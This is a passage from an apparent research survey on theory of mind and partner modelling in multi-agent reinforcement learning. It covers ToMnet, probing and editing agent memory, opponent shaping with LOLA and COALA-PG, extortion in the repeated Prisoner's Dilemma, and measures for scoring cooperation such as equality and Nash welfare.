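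The best-known work on prediction is by Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*. They trained a network called ToMnet to watch agents in small grid worlds and predict their behaviour. It has three parts:

- The character net turns each past episode τⱼ of an agent into a list of numbers and adds them up, e_char = Σⱼ f(τⱼ). The result summarises what kind of agent this is.
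- The mental state net summarises the current episode so far, e_mental = g(τ_now, e_char).
- The prediction net takes both summaries and the current map, and outputs the probabilities of the agent's next action, of which object it will pick up and of where it will spend its time.

The researchers trained all three parts together on many different agents, so that the network learned to model a new agent from little data. In one experiment, they trained it on the behaviour of 120 agents of three kinds: blind agents with a memory, agents that saw a window of 5 by 5 cells but had no memory, and agents with both. When tested on 120 new agents, it inferred their kind from their past behaviour. It also split the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that explored by following walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right.

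Rabinowitz and colleagues then adapted the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether children understand that others can hold false beliefs. In the original, a child watches someone leave an object in one place, sees it moved while that person is away, and has to say where the person now thinks it is. In the grid version, an agent passed its favourite object on the way to a subgoal and then had to return to the object. Sometimes the objects swapped places when the agent reached the subgoal. The agent saw swaps within two cells of it and became much less likely to turn back, but when the swap happened further away, it turned back as before.

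ToMnet's input covered the whole map, including swaps that the agent missed, but it still predicted that distant swaps would affect the agent less. This result held even when the training episodes contained no swaps. ToMnet did slightly overestimate how far the agents could see.

It is debatable whether this amounts to representing a belief. A network that has learned that these agents react mostly to what is near them would make roughly the right predictions without representing what any of them thinks. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a later variant, ToMnet-N. The variant predicted movements accurately in a replication, but the paper attributes this mainly to patterns in the training data, about 10% of which was false-belief scenarios. That explanation can't account for the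 original network's success when trained without any swaps, but the rule about nearby objects might.

In a last experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the watched agents an extra output that reported where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports. They point out that the reports did not affect the agents' actions, because the two were separate outputs from the same memory, so the extra output was in effect a probe. ToMnet never acted alongside the agents it watched, so the work shows only prediction. The researchers called putting such a network inside an acting agent an important next step.

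### Giving an acting agent a model

Several designs put a model of others inside the agent. In *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each agent keeps a probability that its partner is cooperative, and another for what the partner believes about the agent itself. In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Moreno, Hughes and colleagues trained networks to represent beliefs about other agents' beliefs. These agents outperformed agents of equal capacity without such models, and adding further levels of belief helped. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives agents an extra reward for predicting others' beliefs, and needs access to their real beliefs only during training.

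Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025) built a partner model by hand in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*. In active inference, an agent picks the actions it expects to lead to its preferred observations and reduce its uncertainty. Their agent keeps separate beliefs about its own situation, the world, the other agent's situation, and what the other agent believes about the world. To plan a move, it first predicts the other agent's likely moves, given that agent's supposed beliefs and goals. For each of those moves, it updates its own beliefs about the world and evaluates its own options. It then considers what both agents would observe next, and chooses its move by averaging over the other agent's likely moves.

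Pitliya and colleagues demonstrated this on a 3 by 3 grid. Two agents in opposite corners wanted to swap places, and the shortest path for both ran through the centre, where a collision would leave them stuck for good. Without a partner model, both went to the centre and got stuck. When one agent had the model, it expected the other to take the centre and went around it. In a second task, both agents knew of the same apple. Without the model, both went for it, and only one could eat it. With the model, one agent left it to the other, searched elsewhere and found another apple.

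The agents without a partner model are a weak baseline in the first task because they assumed the other agent moved at random. The agents could see each other's positions perfectly, so neither had a false belief for the other to represent. An agent that knew only where the other was heading would probably have gone round too. The researchers also wrote the separate beliefs and the planning procedure themselves, although they gave the agents no preference for avoiding collisions.

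*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) uses partner models to choose between ready-made policies. It illustrates the need for this with a small signalling game in which Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions, and Bob has to guess the number. Each pair that trains together develops its own code, and there are 24 possible one-to-one codes, so a Bob who meets a new Alice has to work out hers over 16 rounds. A single Bob trained with many Alices tended to settle on a fixed compromise, which performed worse as the pool of Alices grew.

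Their method first trains a pool of partners in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup for a shared reward. It then groups the partners by how well they work with each other's teammates. The similarity of pairs A and B is

s(A, B) = [ J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂) ] / [ J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂) ],

where J is the reward that two cooks earn together. If both original pairs earn 100 and the mixed pairs earn 80 and 60, the similarity is 140/200 = 0.7. Each group gets its own policy, trained to work with that group, and its own network for predicting what a member of the group intends to do, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish. One more network predicts intentions for partners of any kind. During play, the agent compares this general network's predictions with those of each group's network, adds up the differences over time, and uses the policy of the group with the smallest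 total.

In six of seven kitchens, this agent did at least as well with new partners as a single policy trained on the whole pool. When the cooks could see only part of the kitchen, it did so in all seven. It did worse without the selection step, which is good evidence that it used its partner model. But the model didn't need to be about intentions, since predicting 44 kinds of intention worked only somewhat better than predicting the partner's six basic actions. So the model seems better described as a way of sorting partners by type than as a representation of their minds.

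### Partner models that nobody built

A network may also learn to represent its partners without any such component. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) tested this with agents that had to spread out over several landmarks. A linear readout of an agent's activations could predict which landmark another agent would end up at. But the agents had adapted so closely to their training partners that each tended to go to one particular landmark, and they did badly with agents that behaved differently. They may therefore have learned little more about their partners' intentions than where each one usually went.

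Mon-Williams and colleagues avoided this by varying the partner. They trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory h from one step to the next, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, o_t), to play Overcooked. Its partner could put ingredients in the pot or serve soup, and had a separate speed for each subtask. They set each speed by making the partner wait a fixed number of steps between actions. They drew the two waits independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 steps in training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in testing. The values 2 and 3 are in both sets, so a test partner with only those waits would not have been new. The agent couldn't see the speeds, but it had an extra action for choosing the partner's subtask.

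The agent itself always waited two steps. When the researchers made it faster, it learned a policy that ignored the partner, presumably because it could do most of the work alone. This fits the paper's main claim that partner models develop only when they affect the reward.

Across five kitchen layouts, the agent got more reward than a network without memory and a recurrent network trained with a single constant partner. It was also better at giving partners the subtask they were faster at. However, for each layout and type of agent, the researchers ran training five times and kept the best run, so the results don't show how reliably training produces such an agent.

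They then recorded the memory of three types of agent while each worked with 46 different partners in the five layouts, with 20 runs per combination. The first type had trained with many partners and could assign their subtasks. The second could assign subtasks but had trained with only one partner. The third had trained with many partners but had no control over what they did. They trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each subtask from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, these probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy then rose for all three types as the agents watched their partners work.

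It rose highest for the agent that had met many partners and could assign their work. The agent that had met many partners but couldn't assign their work ended lowest, below the agent that had trained with only one partner. Meeting a variety of partners was evidently not enough, since an agent gains little from remembering information about a partner that it can't act on.

### Changing the partner and removing sight

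The researchers also changed the partner mid-episode. During training, half of the episodes included a switch at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. In testing, the switch always came at step 300 of 600, from a partner that was fast at ingredients and slow at serving to one that was slow at ingredients and fast at serving. In all three layouts tested, the agent recovered its rate of soup production after the switch. It had assigned the first partner mostly to ingredients, and it assigned the second mostly to serving. Its memory states also moved towards those from episodes in which the partner was a fast server throughout.

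This rules out one simple explanation, that the agent forms an estimate of its partner early in the episode and doesn't update it. But the memory presumably also records which subtask the agent has assigned, and that changed at the same time, which alone could have changed the states.

In a further experiment, the agents knew their own position and orientation and what they were holding, but could not see the partner or the rest of the kitchen. The partners all did the ingredient work and differed in how often they acted at random. Agents that had trained with a range of partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models emerge even without sight. These scores are evidence that the agents adapted to their partners, but they don't show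 how, because an agent could do well just by remembering whether soup had been ready the last few times it went to the pot.

### What the probes leave open

The comparison between training conditions is the strongest part of the study, because a probe's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. The probes could decode some information about the partner even from an agent that had trained with only one partner and had never needed to tell partners apart.

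One reason may be that each probe received the memory averaged over all the steps so far. Suppose one number in the memory records whether the partner moved in the last step. Its average over time is 0.5 for a partner that moves every two steps and 0.2 for one that moves every five. A probe can then read the partner's speed from the average, even though no single memory state contains it and the agent has only single states to act on. The researchers' baseline of random numbers does not test for this, but a probe trained on averages of the raw observations would have.

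An agent that can assign subtasks tends to give partners the work they are fast at. A probe can then partly infer a partner's speed from the agent's record of its own decisions, which may account for some of the advantage of the agents with control. These agents still could not have assigned the work well without detecting their partners' speeds, so their behaviour is better evidence of a partner model than the probes are.

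The study also covers only one game, in which both agents share a reward and have no reason to exploit or mistrust each other. It doesn't test whether partner models make cooperation more likely when interests conflict. The agents represented a partner's skill, not its beliefs or desires. Whether that counts as theory of mind depends on the definition, and Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, see a "ravine" between how scientists and engineers understand the term. The partners also had fixed policies, and the researchers never changed the agent's memory to see what would happen.

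### What changing the memory would show

The most direct test would copy the agent's memory from one episode into the agent in another, halfway through. Both episodes take place in the same kitchen, but the partner in the first is fast at fetching ingredients and the partner in the second is fast at serving. If the agent in the second episode then sends the fast server to fetch ingredients, and corrects itself only after watching the server for a while, the memory held information about the partner and the agent was using it.

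The memory also holds the cooks' positions and the pots' contents, so a swap could disrupt the agent's behavior for reasons unrelated to the partner. As a control, copying in the memory from another episode with the same kind of partner should leave the agent's assignments unchanged. Alternatively, a researcher can edit only the part of the memory that the probe reads by adding a multiple of the probe's weights w, h′ = h + α·w, where α sets the strength. As future work, Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest starting the agent with its memory from an earlier episode to see whether it adapts faster to the same partner.

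Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, carried out this kind of edit on a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The game has no partner, but the method would carry over. Their probes could tell from the agent's memory which way it would later cross each square and which way it would push each box. The probes did far better than others trained on the raw picture of the board. The researchers then built levels with a short and a long route, and added the probes' weights to the memory to make the agent take the long one. As a control, they added the weights of untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar size. The agent has three layers of memory, and the edits succeeded this often:

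| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route: trained probe | Random probe | Agent pushes the box the long way: trained probe | Random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes clearly found something that the agent used. The control matters too, since random edits often worked in about 30% of attempts.

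An edit that has no effect is harder to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on a language model in a navigation task. Researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a run with a different goal or starting position. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the model's action in 456 attempts, while replacing them in all layers always did. A model can evidently hold the same information in several places, so a failed edit in one of them doesn't show that the model ignores it.

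A successful edit can also mislead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that copying activations may transfer correlated information along with the intended kind, or put the network in a state it never normally reaches. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that with several agents, a changed action also changes what the others do next. Researchers therefore have to let the game continue after the edit instead of checking only the next move.

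### Blinding an agent to its own model

A built-in model makes the test easier, because the researcher knows where the information enters the agent. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) trained agents to compete for food on a grid where they could see only nearby cells. A separate network tracked the opponent and produced a heatmap of where it was probably going, which the agent received as an extra layer of its map. When the two networks learned together from scratch, the early heatmaps were noise, so the agent learned to ignore them and rarely used them even after they improved. The researchers therefore had to train the predictor in advance.

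After training, they replaced the heatmap with zeros and measured how much of the agent's advantage over one without a heatmap remained. "Stable" and "unstable" refer to two training settings, the second of which often led the agent without a heatmap to learn badly. The advantage is in items of food per game:

| Map, visibility and training | Opponent | Advantage with heatmap | Advantage with heatmap blanked |
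|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered food, low, stable | Goes to the nearest food | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Scattered food, high, stable | Picks food at random | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Scattered food, high, unstable | Goes to the nearest food | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Dense food, low, unstable | Goes to the nearest food | +0.57 | +0.53 |

On the map with scattered food, blanking the heatmap removed the entire advantage in five of the six conditions with stable training, so these agents relied on their predictions of the opponent. With unstable training, much or nearly all of the advantage remained. In those conditions, the model had mostly helped the agent learn, and the trained agent hardly needed it. Comparing only the scores of agents with and without a partner model would have missed this difference.

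When training was stable, the agents also gained little from the heatmap against an opponent that went to the food closest to them that it could reach before they did, and waited there to keep them from collecting it. Petran and Edelkamp explain that this opponent's intentions centered on the agent, so the agent learned little new from predicting them.

The experiment used three training runs per condition. It is not evidence about cooperation, because the two agents' interests were directly opposed. The researchers also acknowledge that replacing the heatmap with zeros gives the agent an unfamiliar input. Switching off a communication channel has the same problem. Giving the agent a heatmap from a different game would be a better test.

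### What language models do with what they know

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) ran all three kinds of test on language models. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played games including a repeated two-by-two matrix game against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Probes on the models' activations predicted the opponent's strategy more accurately than the models' own answers did when they were asked for it.

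The researchers then pushed the activations towards a different belief about the opponent. In the matrix games, this moved the model's play in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. In a version of poker, the intervention did about as well as chance on gpt-oss. The models also made poor use of the information the probes could decode, since playing the best reply to the decoded strategy would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of the matrix games.

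That last figure is less damning than it seems, because the opponent's strategy is little more than how often it has chosen each action, which can be counted from the game's history. A simple predictor that worked directly from that history did nearly as well as the probes. The same predictor stayed near chance on the matrix game's equilibrium and the opponent's type, so for those the probes were detecting something the models had computed.

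*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an even weaker link. A probe could predict from the activations how firmly an agent was committed to one action, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual values. Yet pushing the activations towards a chosen action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of equal size. The paper warns against concluding that the activations don't matter, because the researchers knew of no direction that would steer this model and so could not check that the method worked.

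Language models can act on written beliefs about an opponent. In *TriEx* (2026), poker-playing models kept notes on each opponent's habits. Changing one item in the notes, with everything else held fixed, shifted the models' choices in a consistent direction. Sobotka and colleagues likewise found that models reacted strongly when the decoded beliefs appeared in the prompt, but the models did not reliably earn more. These edits don't show whether the models would have formed and used the same beliefs without notes.

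## Taking account of how a partner learns

The partner models described so far capture what a partner is like or what it is about to do. If the partner is still learning, the agent's current behaviour also affects how the partner will behave later. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to cooperate with a selfish partner, but also a new way to exploit one.

### Why independent learners defect

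Players who repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma can make each move depend on earlier ones. With tit-for-tat, for example, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, and neither can do better if only one of them changes strategy. Two players who always defect can't gain that way either, so theory alone isn't enough to predict which outcome a pair of learners will reach.

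Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, used these payoffs for the repeated game:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

With these numbers, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

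Suppose a partner's probability of cooperating is higher by r after the agent cooperates than after it defects. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and raises its expected payoff in the next round by 2r, so it is worthwhile only if r is above ½. When agents start from random probabilities, r averages about 0, so both usually learn to defect. Once they nearly always defect, they rarely find out how the other would respond to cooperation. Over 50 training runs, pairs of such agents averaged −1.98 per round by the end, almost exactly the payoff of mutual defection.

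### The second-order term

Write θ¹ and θ² for the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and V¹(θ¹, θ²) and V²(θ¹, θ²) for their long-run returns. A naive learner improves its own policy as if the other agent's were fixed:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ·∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ²).

Here ∇₁V¹ is the gradient, the direction of change in θ¹ that raises V¹ fastest, and δ is the step size. LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness) instead aims for the return that the agent will get after the partner's next learning step, V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²). It assumes that the partner is a naive learner with step size η, so Δθ² = η·∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²). For a small step, the return is approximately

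V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ·∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²).

The partner's step depends on θ¹, because what the partner learns depends on how the agent treats it. Foerster and colleagues differentiate with respect to θ¹, holding ∇₂V¹ constant for simplicity, and get the update

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ·∇₁V¹ + δη·(∇₂V¹)ᵀ·∇₁∇₂V².

The last part, the second-order term, multiplies how much the agent gains when the partner's policy changes by how the agent's own policy alters the direction in which the partner learns. Differentiable inter-agent learning also passed derivatives through another agent, but its agents shared a reward, whereas a LOLA agent uses the derivatives only to increase its own reward.

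A simplified game shows why the term favours reciprocity. Player 2 cooperates with the same probability q in every round. Player 1 cooperates with probability b after a defection and b + r after cooperation, which averages b + r·q. The average payoffs per round are

V¹ = −2 + 2q − (b + r·q) and V² = −2 + 2·(b + r·q) − q.

Player 2's learning step for q is η·(2r − 1), so it learns to cooperate more if r is above ½ and less if r is below ½. Player 1's own updates, leaving out the common factor δ, are:

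| Player 1's parameter | Naive learner | LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| r (reciprocity) | −q | −q + 2η·(2 − r) |
| b (cooperation regardless of what player 2 did) | −1 | −1 |

The naive learner lowers r because reciprocating directly reduces its payoff. With q = 0.5 and r = 0, LOLA raises r when η is above 1/8. It never raises b, because cooperation that player 2 gets regardless of its own action gives player 2 no incentive to cooperate.

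### The original results

When both agents used LOLA with exact gradients, they averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation, and their policies were consistent with tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When they estimated the gradients from sampled games, the average was −1.17 and the share was 66%. Foerster and colleagues also paired different kinds of learner:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
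|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | LOLA that assumes a LOLA partner | −1.14 | −1.17 |

An agent earned more with LOLA than with naive learning against every type of partner tested. A naive learner also earned more against a LOLA agent than against another naive learner, although it earned less than the LOLA agent.

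"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA) also tests its method in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2, so two agents that collect every coin they can earn 0 on average. Naive learners ignored colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour.

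Earlier algorithms had produced reciprocity in such games by training a cooperative and a defecting policy and switching between them with a hand-written rule. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat without having it programmed in. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that this surprised the researchers.

### What LOLA takes for granted

LOLA's update uses the partner's policy parameters and return function, which a real competitor would be unlikely to share. When Foerster and colleagues had agents estimate the partner's parameters from its moves instead, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), which announced the method, adds that LOLA needs a lot of memory and computation and can be unstable when it has to estimate the partner's policy.

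Whether agents learn to cooperate also depends on step sizes. *COLA* (2022) points out that η is the learning rate an agent assumes for its partner, and the real one may differ. In the simplified game above, an η below 1/8 would leave the agents defecting. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes LOLA runs in which both players at times did much worse than under mutual defection, and which would have counted as failures if training had stopped a little earlier. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) found that LOLA can fail to learn tit-for-tat when researchers parameterize the same policies differently.

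Two LOLA agents also each wrongly assume that the other is a naive learner. COLA tries to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent. *LOQA* (2024) instead tries to influence the partner through estimates of how much the partner values each action.

The last weakness is extortion. In the simplified game, let b be 0 and r be 0.6. Since r is above ½, a naive player 2 learns to cooperate in every round. Player 1 then earns −0.6 per round, more than the −1 it would earn from mutual cooperation, while player 2 earns −1.8, only slightly more than if both defected. A selfish agent that understands how its partner learns should therefore prefer this strategy to tit-for-tat.

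### Extortion that turns into cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) attribute cooperation between LOLA agents to extortion itself, because each agent's attempt to extort the other makes cooperation the better reply. Suppose both players reciprocate with r = 0.6. One more cooperative move lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises it by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in the next round, so both gain by cooperating more.

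Their experiments with exact gradients support this account. Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even when the learning-aware agents started out always defecting. When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. Agents trained in a pool of naive and learning-aware partners also learned to cooperate with each other. In a pool of only learning-aware agents, they kept defecting, because without naive learners they never observe how their behaviour changes what a partner learns.

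The account also explains an odd result with LOLA. Agents that anticipated one or a few of their partner's learning steps cooperated, but agents that anticipated as many as 20 did badly. After that many steps, the simulated partner is far from the real one, so the agent in effect trains only against naive learners and learns to extort. Adding the ordinary gradient against the partner's current policy improved the results.

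For agents that learn from sampled games, Meulemans and colleagues developed a method called COALA-PG. The agent plays a series of episodes against a partner that updates its policy between episodes. It remembers all of them, and its reward is its total over the series, so it can learn to influence the partner without access to the partner's parameters or learning rule. The partner learns from the average of B games played in parallel, so any one action has only about 1/B of the influence on that update. COALA-PG therefore credits each action with

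(1/B)·(later reward in the same game and episode) + (1/B)·(reward in later episodes, summed over all B games),

and adds up these contributions over the batch. An earlier method, M-FOS (model-free opponent shaping), lacks the first factor of 1/B. With 16 parallel games, it gives the current episode 16 times too much weight, so the agent tends to take quick gains and neglect its influence on the partner.

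In the Prisoner's Dilemma, three quarters of the partners were naive, and the agents had to infer from a partner's behaviour whether it was naive. COALA-PG agents extorted naive partners and cooperated with each other, while M-FOS agents in the same set-up ended up defecting.

The researchers also tested a two-player version of Cleanup on a 5-by-4 grid, in which agents could freeze each other for five steps. COALA-PG agents left most of the cleaning to naive partners, but these partners still earned more than they did beside agents trained with the other methods. In a mixed pool, COALA-PG agents earned more than those agents, shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often. Both players could see the whole grid, which makes this setting easier than the usual five-player game.

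### Learning about a partner within one game

Meulemans and two of the same co-authors later dropped the explicit naive learners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained recurrent networks on a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. Agents played half of the episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, without knowing which kind of partner they had. To do well, a network has to learn in context, which means working out its partner's strategy during the game and adapting through its memory, without changing its weights.

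With these partners, agents learned to cooperate under two algorithms. One was A2C, a standard method that does not model partners. The other, predictive policy improvement, trains a network to predict the course of the game, including the partner's moves, and uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead before each move.

Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways, and both changes led to mutual defection over ten random seeds:

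| Training condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Learners and fixed strategies, partner not identified | Cooperation |
| Same pool, but the agent receives the fixed partner's probabilities or a label for a learner | Mutual defection |
| Learning partners only | Mutual defection |

The change that identified the partner is the more informative one, because the pool stayed the same. Agents that received this information had no need to infer anything about a partner, and they stopped cooperating with other learners. (For the predictive method, removing the fixed strategies also meant replacing the games on which the network was pretrained, so that comparison changed two things at once.)

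The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism step by step. An agent trained only against fixed strategies found a good reply to each within an episode. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two extortioners then trained together, they moved towards cooperation, but with A2C some of these pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

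An agent that adapts quickly is therefore both the naive learner within an episode, where others can extort it, and the extortioner across episodes, as its weights change.

### How well the results hold up

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tried to reproduce several of these methods before entering them in a tournament. LOLA passed, scoring −1.04 per round compared with −1.06 in the original. They had to rebuild COALA-PG without released code. Their version extorted naive learners, but its mixed-pool training scored 0.035 on a check that required 0.5. LOQA's result appeared in only one of three runs with the published settings.

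A related method, Advantage Alignment, failed in all six runs. According to its formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), it gives more weight to actions that are good for the partner if the agent's own recent results were better than expected, and less if they were worse. The reconstructions may have caused these failures, but most of the evidence for cooperation in mixed pools comes from one group of researchers.

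In the tournament's Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each agent a payoff of 3 per round. LOLA and M-FOS scored only 1.53 and 1.66 against each other, and M-FOS and COALA-PG scored 1.25 and 1.18. Pairing two extortioners is evidently not enough to turn extortion into cooperation. In the experiments of Meulemans and Weis, the extortioners also went on training together.

Lee and colleagues' own agent, DUOS, uses a learning rule that was learned in training and takes as input only the agent's payoffs and the moves played. Against a naive learner, DUOS ended up cooperating in 16.4% of rounds while its partner cooperated in 92.9%. When DUOS instead played its final policy unchanged from the first match, the partner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the changes in DUOS's policy over time led the partner to cooperate. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds.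 This result is weaker evidence that self-interest led to cooperation, because each copy received the average of both copies' returns when DUOS trained against itself.

Most of these experiments have two players, so a defection can only have come from one partner. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that in a ten-player game, agents that judged each other by experience and gossip clearly outperformed LOLA.

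### Minds or learning rules

OpenAI called LOLA "a small step towards agents that model other minds". The LOLA update uses the partner's return function, which is something like what the partner wants, but the researchers supplied that function. The update contains nothing about what the partner believes.

Also, the training procedure takes the partner's learning into account, but the trained agent does not. A trained LOLA agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma is five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. It can't represent how its partner learns, and neither can the agents in Meulemans and colleagues' exact-gradient experiments, which have the same form. Both kinds of agent reciprocate because reciprocity led to higher reward during training.

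Anticipating a partner's learning can therefore cause selfish agents to cooperate, since removing the second-order term brought back defection. But the same ability leads agents to extort naive partners, and to defect against each other when they train only with other learning-aware agents. Whether agents cooperate depends as much on the mix of training partners, which the researchers chose, as on this ability.

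A model of the partner's behaviour can also support cooperation without any model of its learning. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that predicts its partner's reply to each possible action, then values the outcome as if it were in the partner's place, using its own reward estimates. Adding this value to its own gave a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gave a hostile one. By switching between the two policies, a single agent led ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. The researchers built the reciprocity into the method, through both the added value and the switching rule.

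The agents of Weis and colleagues are the best candidates for social understanding, because they had to infer a partner's strategy from its moves and stopped cooperating when they no longer needed to infer it. But a network could learn to cooperate after retaliation and defect otherwise without representing the partner as an agent with aims. The study compared behaviour and did not examine the networks' memory. Copying an agent's memory from a game against one partner into a game against another, as suggested above for the cooking agents, would show whether the agent stores an estimate of its partner and acts on it.

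## Scoring cooperation by its outcomes

Most papers on cooperation report how well the group did. When all the agents share one reward, that reward is the obvious score. In a mixed-motive game, the group's total reward can be misleading, because it may rise while some agents earn nothing or spend their time attacking each other.

### Four group measures

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, proposed four measures for the game now called Harvest. Here N is the number of agents, T is the number of steps in an episode and Rᵢ is agent i's total reward.

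- Efficiency is the group's reward per step: U = Σᵢ Rᵢ / T.
- Equality is E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N·Σᵢ Rᵢ). The part after the minus sign is the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality.
- Sustainability is S = (1/N)·Σᵢ tᵢ, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i collects its rewards.
- Peace is P = (N·T − Z)/T, where Z is the number of steps that agents spend out of the game after a beam has hit them.

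Researchers average all four over many episodes. (Perolat and colleagues describe efficiency as an average over players, but their formula divides by T, and other papers report the plain total. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.)

Suppose four agents earn 30, 30, 0 and 0, for a total of 60. Of the 16 ordered pairs of agents, eight have earnings that differ by 30, for a sum of 240. Dividing by 2 × 4 × 60 = 480 gives 0.5, so equality is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If each agent earns 10 instead, the total is only 40 but equality is 1. Which group cooperated better depends on how much inequality one accepts for the extra 20.

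When one agent gets everything, equality is 1/N, not 0, so the minimum for four agents is 0.25. Equality is also not meaningful when fines push the group's total reward to zero or below.

Sustainability is about 100 if agents strip the orchard in the first 200 steps, and about 500 if they harvest steadily for 1,000 steps. The score can be misleading in Cleanup, because a group that leaves the river dirty for the first half of the episode scores higher simply by collecting its apples late.

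### Higher scores through conflict

Perolat and colleagues' own experiment shows why one or two of these measures are not enough. Its twelve selfish agents first stripped the field and then learned to remove their rivals, as described earlier for Harvest with a removal beam. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.

From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their original levels, while peace fell steadily. Someone who saw only the first two scores might conclude that the agents had learned restraint.

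In a second experiment, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. That agent took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably, while the others depleted most of the rest of the map. Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial and error may sometimes be enough to manage a shared resource, without advanced cognitive abilities.

Group reward also rises when agents get better at the game. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues hid some of the rules from the agents. Nearly every language model earned more in the second trial than in the first, as it discovered which tools cleaned which waste, even though fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning.

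### Who gets the reward

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained groups of five agents in Cleanup with rewards that depended partly on how the others were doing. The most productive group earned 1,530 in total. Its richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. A group of another type of agent earned about 12% less but divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally.

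To capture this, they report the lowest return of any agent and the Nash welfare, which is a kind of geometric mean:

NW = exp[ (1/N)·Σᵢ log(1 + Rᵢ) ] − 1.

The productive group scores 70 and the equal one 270. In the four-agent example, Nash welfare is 4.6 for the returns 30, 30, 0 and 0, and 10 for the equal returns. The median return, which some studies use because it reflects both efficiency and equality, gives the opposite ranking, with 15 for the unequal group and 10 for the equal one.

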